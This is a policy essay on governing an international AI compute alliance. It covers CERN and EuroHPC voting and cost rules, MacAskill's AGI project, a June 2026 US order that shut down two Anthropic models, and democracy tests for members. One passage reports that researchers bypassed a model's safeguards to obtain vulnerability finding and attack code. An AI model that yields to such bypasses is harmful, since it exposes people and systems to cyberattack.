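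If all 25 states vote, no state can block a recommendation alone. Germany and the United Kingdom can block one together because they pay 35.5 percent. The nine smallest contributors can also block one together, although they pay less than 6 percent.

Members also compete for CERN's contracts. CERN rates each member state by dividing its share of the supply contracts by its share of the budget. If a state pays 20 percent of the budget and its firms win 15 percent of the contracts, the ratio is 0.75, and CERN classes any member below 1 as "poorly balanced". CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists 18 of the 25 members as poorly balanced for the year starting in March 2026, including Germany and the United Kingdom. Some of these members qualify for tenders with restricted competition.

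A compute alliance would find it harder to spread contracts among its members, since much of its money would go to a few chip companies. It could still share out the work on buildings, cooling and power.

### Paying less for fewer rights

Associate members of CERN pay at least 10 percent of what they would owe as full members, with a minimum of about a million Swiss francs. They can join the scientific programme and speak at many meetings, but they have no vote. India, an associate member, pays 18.9 million francs in 2026, more than 11 of the full members do.

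CERN's agreement with Cyprus, published as *Ν. 4(IIΙ) 2026* (2026) in the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus, shows how CERN keeps associates from getting more than they pay for. The combined value of contracts for Cypriot firms and jobs for Cypriot citizens should not exceed the country's annual dues. When the total approaches that limit, CERN can stop considering Cypriot bids and job applications. A compute alliance could apply the same rule to machine time.

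According to CERN, states preparing for full membership pay at least 25 percent of full dues at first, and their payments rise at a rate the Council agrees. This stage normally lasts two to five years. Cyprus entered it in 2016. In 2023 CERN's reviewers found that Cyprus had met its obligations but that its community of physicists was still too small and needed more funding. Cyprus asked to become an ordinary associate instead, and its parliament approved the change in 2026. A compute alliance would also need a lasting associate status for states that keep the rules but cannot take on full membership.

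### The break with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and its institutes worked there under a cooperation agreement. The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, but let the agreement run until it expired on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes were affected. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre near Moscow.

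CERN did not have to prove a breach because it let the agreement expire, but the agreement ended only 33 months after the invasion. An alliance that shared frontier computing power could not wait that long. It could give outside partners access for a year at a time and reserve the right to suspend that access immediately.

Removing a full member would have been harder. CERN's convention allows it only if the state has failed to fulfil its obligations under the convention and two-thirds of all members agree. The convention does not mention invading a neighbour. A compute alliance that wanted to expel members for aggression would have to list it as a ground in its treaty.

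### Why an AI cluster would differ from CERN

CERN's members pay for a vote, contracts and a place in the research, but not for exclusive access to its results. Its convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish what it finds. Scientists from non-member countries, including many Americans, take part in its experiments, and physicists in Moscow can still read the papers.

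A secure AI cluster would have to screen its users and keep some models and methods secret. Outsiders would therefore lose more by being excluded than they do at CERN, and members would have more reason to argue over who gets in. Members would also have to divide the cluster's computing time, whereas thousands of physicists can analyse the same particle collisions. This makes CERN's rules a better guide to setting dues and votes than to allocating computing time.

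### How EuroHPC divides machine time

EuroHPC is the closest working example because it links computing time to payment. Under EuroHPC's founding law, adopted in 2021, the European Union can pay up to half the cost of a top supercomputer and up to 35 percent of the cost of a mid-range one. It receives the same share of the computing time. The host state, or group of host states, pays the rest and gets the remaining time.

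The EU's share is open to users across the union, so a Maltese researcher can apply to use a machine in Finland. Public-sector users and small firms working on innovations pay nothing. Other commercial users pay market prices and can use no more than 20 percent of the EU's time. The EU can also claim immediate access in an emergency or for its security and defence. A compute alliance would need a similar rule, but with a limit on the hours so that its strongest member could not declare emergencies just to get more computing time.

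States outside the EU can also join EuroHPC. The 2021 law listed Norway and Iceland as members, and admitted Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey if they were associated with a relevant EU funding programme. Users in associated countries can apply for the EU's share of computing time. Non-EU members sit on EuroHPC's board and can help pay for a machine, but they cannot host one.

Their votes depend on the subject. The EU always holds half the votes, and the law divides the other half in different ways.

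| Decision | Who shares the other half | What a proposal needs |
|---|---|---|
| General administration, such as admitting members | All participating states, equally | The EU and at least half of the states' votes |
| Plans for new supercomputers and the choice of hosts | EU member states only | The EU and 55 percent of those states, with 65 percent of their population |
| Purchase or disposal of a particular supercomputer | States that help fund it, in proportion to their contributions | 75 percent of all votes |

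In the last case, a decision needs 75% of the votes. The EU has 50%, so the other funders must provide 25 of their 50 percentage points. The EU can block every decision in the table but cannot make any of them alone. A state that misses its payments loses its vote until it pays. This is much stricter than the rule at CERN, where a member keeps its vote until it owes more than two years' dues.

### Europe's AI facilities in 2026

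EuroHPC's AI Factories are supercomputing centres equipped and staffed for AI work. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* and *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describe three routes by which companies can apply for time. Allocations are measured in GPU hours (one AI chip running for one hour).

| Route | Allocation | How EuroHPC decides |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small trials for new users | First come, first served; access within two working days |
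| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months | First come, first served; approval within four working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU hours over at most a year | Evaluation of applications, with two deadlines a month |

Scientists and public bodies have a separate route to computing time. Up to 30 percent of EuroHPC's share of the time can go to industrial innovation, according to slides by the ADR Association (2025), a European group for AI, data and robotics. On a machine where EuroHPC's share is half, companies would get at most 15 percent of the total time this way.

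A Fast Lane allocation is enough to run about 23 chips for three months. Queues work well for allocations of that size because a mistaken award wastes little computing time. But one award for a frontier training run could displace hundreds of smaller projects, so an alliance's members would need to agree in advance on a schedule for runs that large.

EuroHPC is also preparing for much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which created them, lets the EU pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of a site's computing infrastructure. Participating states must at least match the EU's payment, and a consortium that can include private companies covers the rest. The EU and the states get computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the EU paid 17 percent for a site with 100,000 chips and the states together paid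 the same, each side would get the equivalent of 17,000 chips and the consortium would keep 66,000.

This arrangement gives governments a guaranteed share of a large cluster for about a third of the capital cost. But most of the machine is left to the consortium and its customers, so safety rules that applied only to the public share would leave out most of the computing. The regulation partly addresses this by giving the public funders a veto over access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns. It also restricts foreign companies' participation in the consortium, though companies from countries that sign a cooperation agreement would generally be exempt.

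The same regulation removes the 2021 law's instruction that EuroHPC focus on civilian uses. For a compute alliance whose members also wanted to cooperate on defence, this would be a more useful precedent than CERN's ban on military work.

### MacAskill's international AGI project

MacAskill's plan would pool computing power instead of dividing it. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, he proposes that governments jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, an international body set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

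The project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project without its approval. Half the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

| Holder | Share of equity |
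|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent |
| The other eight founders together | 15 percent |
| Countries in good standing | 10 percent |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23 percent |

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and each country's share of the votes would match its equity. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. MacAskill accepts this because he doubts that the United States would join on any other terms. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

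Without the founders' test, the United States could reach a two-thirds majority alone. Companies could buy equity but not votes, so if they bought 22 of the 23 percent on sale, and the project counted only shares that carried votes, the United States would have 52 of 78 votes, which is exactly two-thirds. If unsold shares did not count, it would have slightly more than two-thirds before any of the 23 percent was sold. Under the founders' test it would still need the support of five of the other eight founders, but MacAskill's draft treaty leaves that test out. Negotiators who copied the draft could give the United States control over even the largest decisions.

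MacAskill also suggests physical checks on the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If one founder could use a switch alone, a state with about 2 percent of the equity could stop the whole project. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a milder version, in which each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only its own chips.

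Outsiders would share the profits if they did not attack members or train very large models without permission. The project would divide half of their 10 percent equally among qualifying countries and the other half by population. If the project made a profit of $100 billion in a year and 150 countries qualified, a country with 1 percent of their combined population would get $33 million from the equal half and $50 million from the other, or $83 million in all. Qualifying countries could also buy access to some of the project's models, but only members could buy frontier chips.

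These payments would give outsiders a reason to cooperate without making them members. But the project's voters would decide who was in good standing, so a country could lose these payments through a decision it had little influence over. MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress and has become more hesitant about it since he first wrote it. He now gives more weight to the chance that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims.

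### Dividing 100,000 chips among three members

Suppose three states buy 100,000 chips together. State A pays 60 percent of the cost, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. They reserve 20 percent of the chips for joint safety research and divide the other 80,000 in proportion to payment.

| State | Share of cost | Chips for its own use | Chips it funds for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 percent | 48,000 | 12,000 |
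| B | 30 percent | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| C | 10 percent | 8,000 | 2,000 |

C's 8,000 chips may be too few to train a frontier model. But if the treaty divides time instead of chips, C can use all 80,000 for a tenth of the year, or about 36 days. B would get about 110 days and A about 219. The members would have to take turns, and the first turn on new chips would be worth the most, so they could rotate the order or bid for the first turn.

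The voting rule determines how safe these shares are. The next table shows which groups could pass a proposal under three rules. The double majority requires support from more than half the members, who must together make more than half the payments.

| In favour | Share of payments | Votes by payment | One vote each | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60 percent | **Passes** | Fails | Fails |
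| B and C | 40 percent | Fails | **Passes** | Fails |
| A and B | 90 percent | **Passes** | **Passes** | **Passes** |
| A and C | 70 percent | **Passes** | **Passes** | **Passes** |

If votes were allotted by payment, A could decide everything alone. It could abolish the safety reserve and take all 20,000 chips. If each state had one vote, B and C could outvote A and split the 80,000 chips equally. Each state would get about 26,667, so C's share would more than triple, while A would lose over 21,000 chips it had paid for. A would do better to buy its own chips than to join on those terms.

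The double majority prevents both outcomes, because A needs a partner and the other two need A. It still gives A a veto, as would any rule that requires more than half the payments when one member provides 60 percent. CERN avoids this because its largest contributor pays only a fifth of the budget. The alliance could cap A's share of the payment votes at 45 percent and give B and C the other 55 percent, so that together they could overrule A, but a state that supplied most of the money would probably reject that cap.

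Raising the payment threshold could weaken the smallest member instead of protecting it. If a proposal needed support from members who make 75 percent of payments, A and C would fall short with 70 percent. Only proposals backed by both A and B could pass, so C's vote would never matter. At 50 percent, A can pass a proposal with either B or C, so C has as much bargaining power as B despite paying a third as much.

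Under a double majority, A and C could also vote to take B's 24,000 chips and keep 12,000 each. All three members might be tempted to abolish the safety reserve, since each would gain chips for its own use while losing research whose benefits are mostly shared. The treaty should therefore fix the formula for dividing time and the minimum reserve, and require unanimity to change either. EuroHPC's rule on proportional time is similarly set in law, so an ordinary board vote cannot change it. Members could still decide budgets, schedules and new purchases by double majority.

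If A were accused of a breach, the alliance would have to leave A out of both counts, and B and C would both have to agree to suspend it.

The treaty would also have to settle what happens when a member leaves. If B stopped paying and the other two split the running costs in proportion to their old shares, A's share would rise from 60 to 86 percent and C's from 10 to 14 percent. A CERN member that gives notice in 2027 remains a member until the end of 2028, while EuroHPC requires only six months' notice. A notice period as long as CERN's would give the remaining members more time to find another partner or sell B's computing time.

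## Can members rely on the United States, and could they do without it?

The United States, the alliance's main supplier, could also break its promises, and a member state would be most exposed after building its public services around American chips and models. Economists call it hold-up when a supplier uses a partner's dependence to change the bargain after the partner has committed itself.

Suppose a country would gain 100 from running its hospitals and tax offices on an American model. Adapting them costs 60 and access costs 20, so the country expects to come out 20 ahead. It cannot recover the 60 once it is spent, so it would then pay anything up to 100 to keep the model. If the supplier raises the price to 70, the country pays and ends up 30 worse off than if it had never started. A government that foresees this will not adapt its hospitals, and the supplier loses a customer. Both sides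 therefore gain if the supplier can bind itself to a price in advance.

The supplier could also demand a policy change instead of money, such as the repeal of a tax on American technology companies. In 1978, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained that companies often avoid hold-up by merging. States cannot merge with their suppliers, so they need other safeguards.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how governments acquire this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for payments or data tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, the payment-messaging network SWIFT disconnected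 Iranian banks under European law and American pressure.

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer's government can seek customers' data and cut off their access. Anthropic kept the data of Fable 5 customers for 30 days to detect misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American authorities could seek that data, and in June 2026 they showed that they could also cut off the model.

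### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack.

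At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

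Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic answered that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

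Fear of Chinese and Russian spies does not explain why the order covered Britain and Japan. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these legal grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country. The firm adds that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

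*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. If those observers were right, allies lost access because of a domestic dispute between the US government and Anthropic.

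Britain first sought an exemption for itself. Its government lobbied the White House over the weekend, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for the whole world.

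A European Commission spokesperson objected on behalf of allies in general, saying on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). President Macron of France, who was hosting the G7 summit that week, called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed (Newsday, 2026).

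The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models for cyberdefence. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, also reported Macron's argument that nobody would buy American AI if it might stop working at any moment.

Washington relaxed the controls for American organisations first. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

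In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised the American government expanded early access to test its most capable future models. Washington did not promise to consult the allies next time.

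Allies' access has remained uneven. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, but it did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their access depends on each company's choices as well as the US government's, so an alliance's terms would have to bind both.

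The June order was not hold-up in the strict sense, because Washington asked its allies for nothing. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. A threat of retaliation may deter a supplier that is calculating how much it can extract from a partner, but it is a weak safeguard against one that does not consider the partner.

### Making the supplier's promise credible

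A treaty would give allies a legal claim, though American courts might not enforce it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Congress can also override a treaty with a later law. Trade treaties usually contain an exception for national security, and a compute treaty with a broad version of that exception would have changed nothing in June.

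Congress could give members stronger protection by writing the promise into export law. The law could forbid the Commerce Department to cut off a member without a specific finding about that member, and let the member sue. Had such a law existed in June, a judge might have suspended the order for Britain and Japan. Legal challenges are difficult now because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most ordinary judicial review. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada did sue, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

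A security pact gives little protection if it does not mention computing power. Australia and Britain belong to AUKUS, a defence partnership with the United States that covers AI and quantum technology. Yet they have no established way to use the American government supercomputers that the Department of Energy is linking for AI research under its Genesis Mission. The department signed agreements with 24 partners in December 2025, all of them American (Sofi 2026, *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*).

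A 30-day notice period would have helped most in June, since the dispute lasted 18 days. Anthropic could have trained its new filter while allied users kept working. But Washington would not accept a month's delay in a real emergency, and its allies should not want one either, because attackers could use an unsafe model against them too. The alliance could allow an immediate suspension of up to three days and require other members' consent to extend it. Under that rule, allies would have lost three days of access instead of 18, unless the other members had been convinced of the danger.

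An exemption for allies would also have needed preparation. Anthropic could not tell British users from Russian ones on a Friday evening, so a special deal for Britain might not have restored service there immediately. Members should register their hospitals, agencies and important companies with providers in advance, so that a provider could keep those accounts open while closing the rest.

Arbitration would have come too late to restore much access. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's emergency procedure, an arbitrator normally has 15 days to rule after receiving the file, so a ruling could have prevented at most the last three days of the 18-day shutdown. Arbitrators could award compensation later, but the sum would be too small to deter the US government. A state that paid $20 million a month for access would have lost about $12 million worth of service.

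Having chips in Britain would not have restored access to Fable 5, because Britain did not have the model's weights. The order would still have applied to an American company running the weights on servers in London. A copy on the British government's own servers could have kept running, at the risk of breaking American law, but Anthropic would be reluctant to hand one over. Local chips would still have let Britain switch important services to a freely available model without waiting for a foreign cloud provider.

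Some members could threaten to withhold supplies of their own. The Netherlands could stop ASML from shipping lithography machines, and South Korea could stop selling the high-bandwidth memory that goes into AI chips. Withholding the machines would barely have affected chip production within 18 days, because a factory needs months to install one and start using it. A memory embargo would hurt Nvidia sooner, but it would also deprive South Korean companies of some of their best customers.

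Such threats work mainly by making officials hesitate. Kessler's testimony suggests that nobody outside the Commerce Department had to weigh the decision in June. A duty to consult the State Department and the affected allies before cutting off those allies would add almost no burden, and it would at least ensure that somebody raised the consequences.

American companies also have a commercial interest in keeping foreign customers' trust. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls serving as acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic. The Obama administration made reforms, but distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The prospect of losing trust is a weak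 restraint on an official handling an emergency, because the damage builds up over years and companies suffer it.

### Two plans for building without Washington

The middle powers could respond by developing their own frontier models together. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, seven months before the June controls. They argue that mid-sized economies face a choice between relying on foreign models, which others can withdraw, and using less AI, which would leave them poorer and weaker. A partnership would guarantee its members access to the models they develop together.

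Pooling makes economic sense because training a model is a fixed cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the proposal, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Ten countries can split the cost of training one model, then each pay for as much use as they need.

Leicht's plan, published just after the June order, is far more expensive. It would cost about $500 billion over four years and use about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. Leicht proposes starting with the EU, Canada and Australia, and allowing Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. The annual cost would be about half a percent of the three founders' combined GDP.

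| Item in Leicht's plan | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Electricity subsidies and other payments to win public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Taking over supercomputers and renting others at the start | $25 billion |
| Grid improvements and power stations | $10 billion |
| Electricity | $3 billion |
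| Foreign AI agents for coding and research | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

Abecassis and colleagues give much smaller figures because they price single pieces of equipment and single training runs rather than annual budgets. They project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, excluding staff, and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. If the partnership bought a leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028, it would spend about $40 billion, about a seventh of what Leicht allows for chips and data centres.

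Most of the remaining difference comes from what the chips would be used for. Leicht measures against all the computing power that one major American laboratory plans to add. Such a laboratory needs chips for thousands of experiments, for training after the main run, and for the AI agents that now do much of its coding. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that staying at the frontier takes continuous research, but do not estimate its total cost. They hope to need less computing power by choosing promising methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral did when they built cheaper models that were somewhat behind the best.

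Neither set of numbers is precise. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their projection method is unreliable. They project that a training run will cost $1.1 billion by 2026, but note that Amodei expected $5–10 billion. Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude. For example, Leicht's plan sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years of those salaries would total less than $5 billion.

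The planned European sites would fall far short of Leicht's target of 3 million chips. Abecassis and colleagues expect five EU gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each. If governments made only the minimum matching payment under the EU's funding rules, they would control about a third of that capacity, or 170,000 chips. That is less than 6 percent of the target, so the partnership would have to buy most of the rest or persuade private owners to sell it computing time.

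Training a model across borders is becoming easier. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe techniques that let data centres in several countries train one model together. France's national supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are developing ways to do this while keeping each country's data within its borders. But nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models, and they do not give members any more chips.

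Talent may also be scarcer than it looks. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left long ago for American laboratories, and a partnership would have to win them back. Leicht proposes offering seven founders packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each.

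### Is a second-best model worth having?

The two plans differ on what the partnership would achieve if its models never matched the best. Abecassis and colleagues expect it would still produce useful data, skills and infrastructure. Leicht thinks a "fast-follower", which stays some months behind the frontier, solves the wrong problem. In Leicht's view, its model would be too weak to protect its owners if Washington withheld the best models, and nobody would need it if Washington kept selling them.

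That argument leaves out temporary interruptions, such as the one in June. A hospital that loses its best model for 18 days can manage with one that is six months older. Anthropic also found in its own tests that several weaker models could do the cybersecurity work that had prompted the order. A follower would be much less useful if Washington withheld the best models for years, since the gap could grow.

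A fallback model would also cost much less than a frontier one, because the partnership would not have to match every advance. Having one would reduce what members stood to lose if Washington changed the terms, though it would not make them equal to the United States. In the hospital example, a country that could switch to a model worth 50 would refuse to pay more than 50 to keep the American one, so the supplier could no longer charge 70.

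### Would the partners hold together?

Washington could break up a partnership by making a better offer to one member. Leicht imagines it promising Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. This is plausible because in June Britain sought an exemption for itself before its allies had agreed on a joint response. Washington had no interest in a separate deal then, but a serious rival project would give it a reason to make one.

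Such offers could cost Washington little. Suppose six states share a project that costs 300, so each pays 50, and each expects benefits worth 80. Washington can lure one away by offering just over 30, the member's net gain. The other five must then pay 60 each and gain only 20, so the next offer can be smaller. After a second state leaves, the remaining four pay 75 each and gain 5. Once a third leaves, the last three would have to pay 100 each for benefits worth 80, so the project collapses. Washington has then spent just over 55 to stop a project that would have brought its six members total benefits of 480.

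Leicht's remedy is for members to commit most of their money and other resources early, in a form that they lose if they leave. Suppose each member in the example has already paid 30 that it cannot recover. Staying now costs only the remaining 20, so the first offer has to exceed 60, and Washington would need to spend about 226 to make the project collapse. This protection doesn't exist until members have paid, so the United States would do best to make its offers while the treaty is still under negotiation.

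The partnership would also still need American chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, where Leicht also works, reject a coalition without the United States because they consider its technology and capital indispensable. Abecassis and colleagues largely accept the point about technology, since they assume continued access to American companies' hardware. Leicht largely accepts it too, and expects buying chips without American interference to be harder than building the data centres.

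Leicht would protect the purchases with a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales, the members would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and memory from the American supply chain. Nvidia, which needs those inputs, would have a reason to lobby for the sales to continue. But the memory would have to come mainly from South Korea, and Leicht doubts South Korea would join. Without South Korea, the shield would depend heavily on ASML, whose machines are already partly subject to American export rules. Withholding the machines would also hurt TSMC, which would make the partnership's own chips.

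The project would also depend on American models until it had good ones of its own. Leicht budgets for 18 months of foreign AI agents, which an order like the one in June could cut off in an afternoon. Leicht doubts that governments will ever take the risk, and thinks securing access to American AI is the better course for now.

Even so, depending on American chips is safer than depending on American models. A state that owns its chips and has a usable model can keep both running after an export ban, unless it has accepted remote controls on the hardware. Its computing power would gradually fall behind, but it would have months to negotiate. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost both models on the day of the order. A middle power could therefore join an American-led alliance and still help pay for a shared fallback model. Washington might object to the expense or the duplication, but that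 would be harder if the alliance's terms allowed members to keep a fallback.

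## Should the alliance admit only democracies?

The proposals for a democratic alliance include no test for whether a country is a democracy. Published indices could provide one, but they differ on some of the states an alliance would most want as members. India would fail three of the four obvious tests based on these indices, and the United States would fail one.

### Where two indices draw the line

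Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), an annual survey from an American non-profit, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties. It then rates the country Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

*Democracy Report 2026*, from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, sorts countries into four types, defined here as in Our World in Data. In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose either the government or the legislature in multi-party elections. An electoral autocracy holds such elections but restricts the freedoms that would make them fair. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also protects minorities and has courts and a legislature that restrain the government.

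An alliance could set its minimum standard for entry at the highest or second-highest level of either V-Dem's scale or Freedom House's ratings.

| Country | Freedom House: Free | Freedom House: at least Partly Free | V-Dem: liberal democracy | V-Dem: at least electoral democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Guyana | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| India | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
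| Hungary | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Indonesia | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| United Arab Emirates | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Qatar | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

For the first time in 50 years, V-Dem does not count the United States as a liberal democracy, The Wire reported. Freedom House still rates the country Free, although it has lost more points than any other country with that rating, according to IntelliNews' *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*. If the alliance admitted only countries that V-Dem counts as liberal democracies, it would exclude the United States, even though it depends on American chips.

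Even on one scale, a small change in the cut-off changes the result. Freedom House gives Hungary 65 points and India 62. A cut-off of 60 would admit both, 63 would admit only Hungary, and 66 would admit neither. India scores higher on political rights (31 to 24) and Hungary scores higher on civil liberties (41 to 31), so founders who cared most about elections would prefer India, while those who cared most about surveillance and free speech would prefer Hungary. Negotiators who had already decided which states they wanted could find a defensible test that admitted them.

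The ratings also lag behind events. The 2026 editions describe 2025, so Hungary's score predates the election that removed Viktor Orbán. They can also change quickly. In the latest edition, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia dropped below V-Dem's line between democracy and autocracy, while Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria rose above it. V-Dem cautions that its classification is less certain for countries near a threshold, according to Democracy Without Borders. An alliance that delivered chips over five years could not sensibly start and stop deliveries each time a country crossed the line. It could require a country to stay on one side of the line for several years, or use the indices as evidence and leave the decision to a panel.

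### The dispute over the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Qatar fail every version of a democracy requirement because hereditary rulers govern both and neither permits political parties. Both have signed Pax Silica anyway. Their governments can approve data centres quickly, pay for them and override local opposition. The two countries are also well placed to serve customers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East.

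Phillips-Robins and colleagues would avoid relying on the Gulf states because the rulers have close ties with China and an interest in using AI for surveillance. They also note the danger of military attack. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

The United States has cared more about a country's loyalty than about whether it holds elections. It relaxed its chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

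Only some of the objections to Gulf members concern their form of government. An alliance can guard against chips leaking to China with inspections and location checks, which it would need in democracies as well. Better air defences or smaller sites would reduce the danger of an Iranian attack. Surveillance by the host government is harder to prevent, because the officials who could stop it answer to the same rulers as those who carry it out.

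A democracy test meant to exclude the Gulf monarchies could also exclude India, which generated about 1,900 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 800 for the six Gulf states together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count India as a democracy and include its electricity when they argue that the coalition could comfortably outproduce China. V-Dem does not classify India as a democracy, so the coalition would lose that electricity if it used V-Dem's classification.

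### What supports a democratic test?

The main argument for admitting only democracies is that the alliance should not supply the tools of repression. Amodei fears that powerful AI could make autocracy permanent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain how that might happen. Autocrats have needed skilled workers, who may demand rights, and capable armies, which may turn on them. AI could replace some of the workers and make it cheaper to watch everyone else.

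There is good evidence that such governments would use the tools. Many authoritarian states, including China, already spend as much on internal security as on external defence. V-Dem finds media censorship in 32 of the 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic. The claim that AI would make authoritarian rule permanent, however, is a forecast. It is also uncertain how much an alliance could prevent by withholding advanced chips, since a police force needs far less computing power to recognise faces than a laboratory needs to train a frontier model.

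Supporters also expect democracies to be more open about accidents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the drying up of the Aral Sea, two cases in which Soviet officials suppressed dissent and avoided reporting bad news. They also quote Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who argues that authoritarian regimes are more likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI.

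Two Soviet disasters illustrate this argument but do not show how often each kind of government hides its failures. Democracies have hidden failures too. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, withheld the full report on a 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor, and the public did not see it for 30 years. Still, democracies have more ways to expose what a government hides. For example, the head of BIS had to answer questions from Congress, which is how allies learned that no other agency had reviewed the June order against Anthropic.

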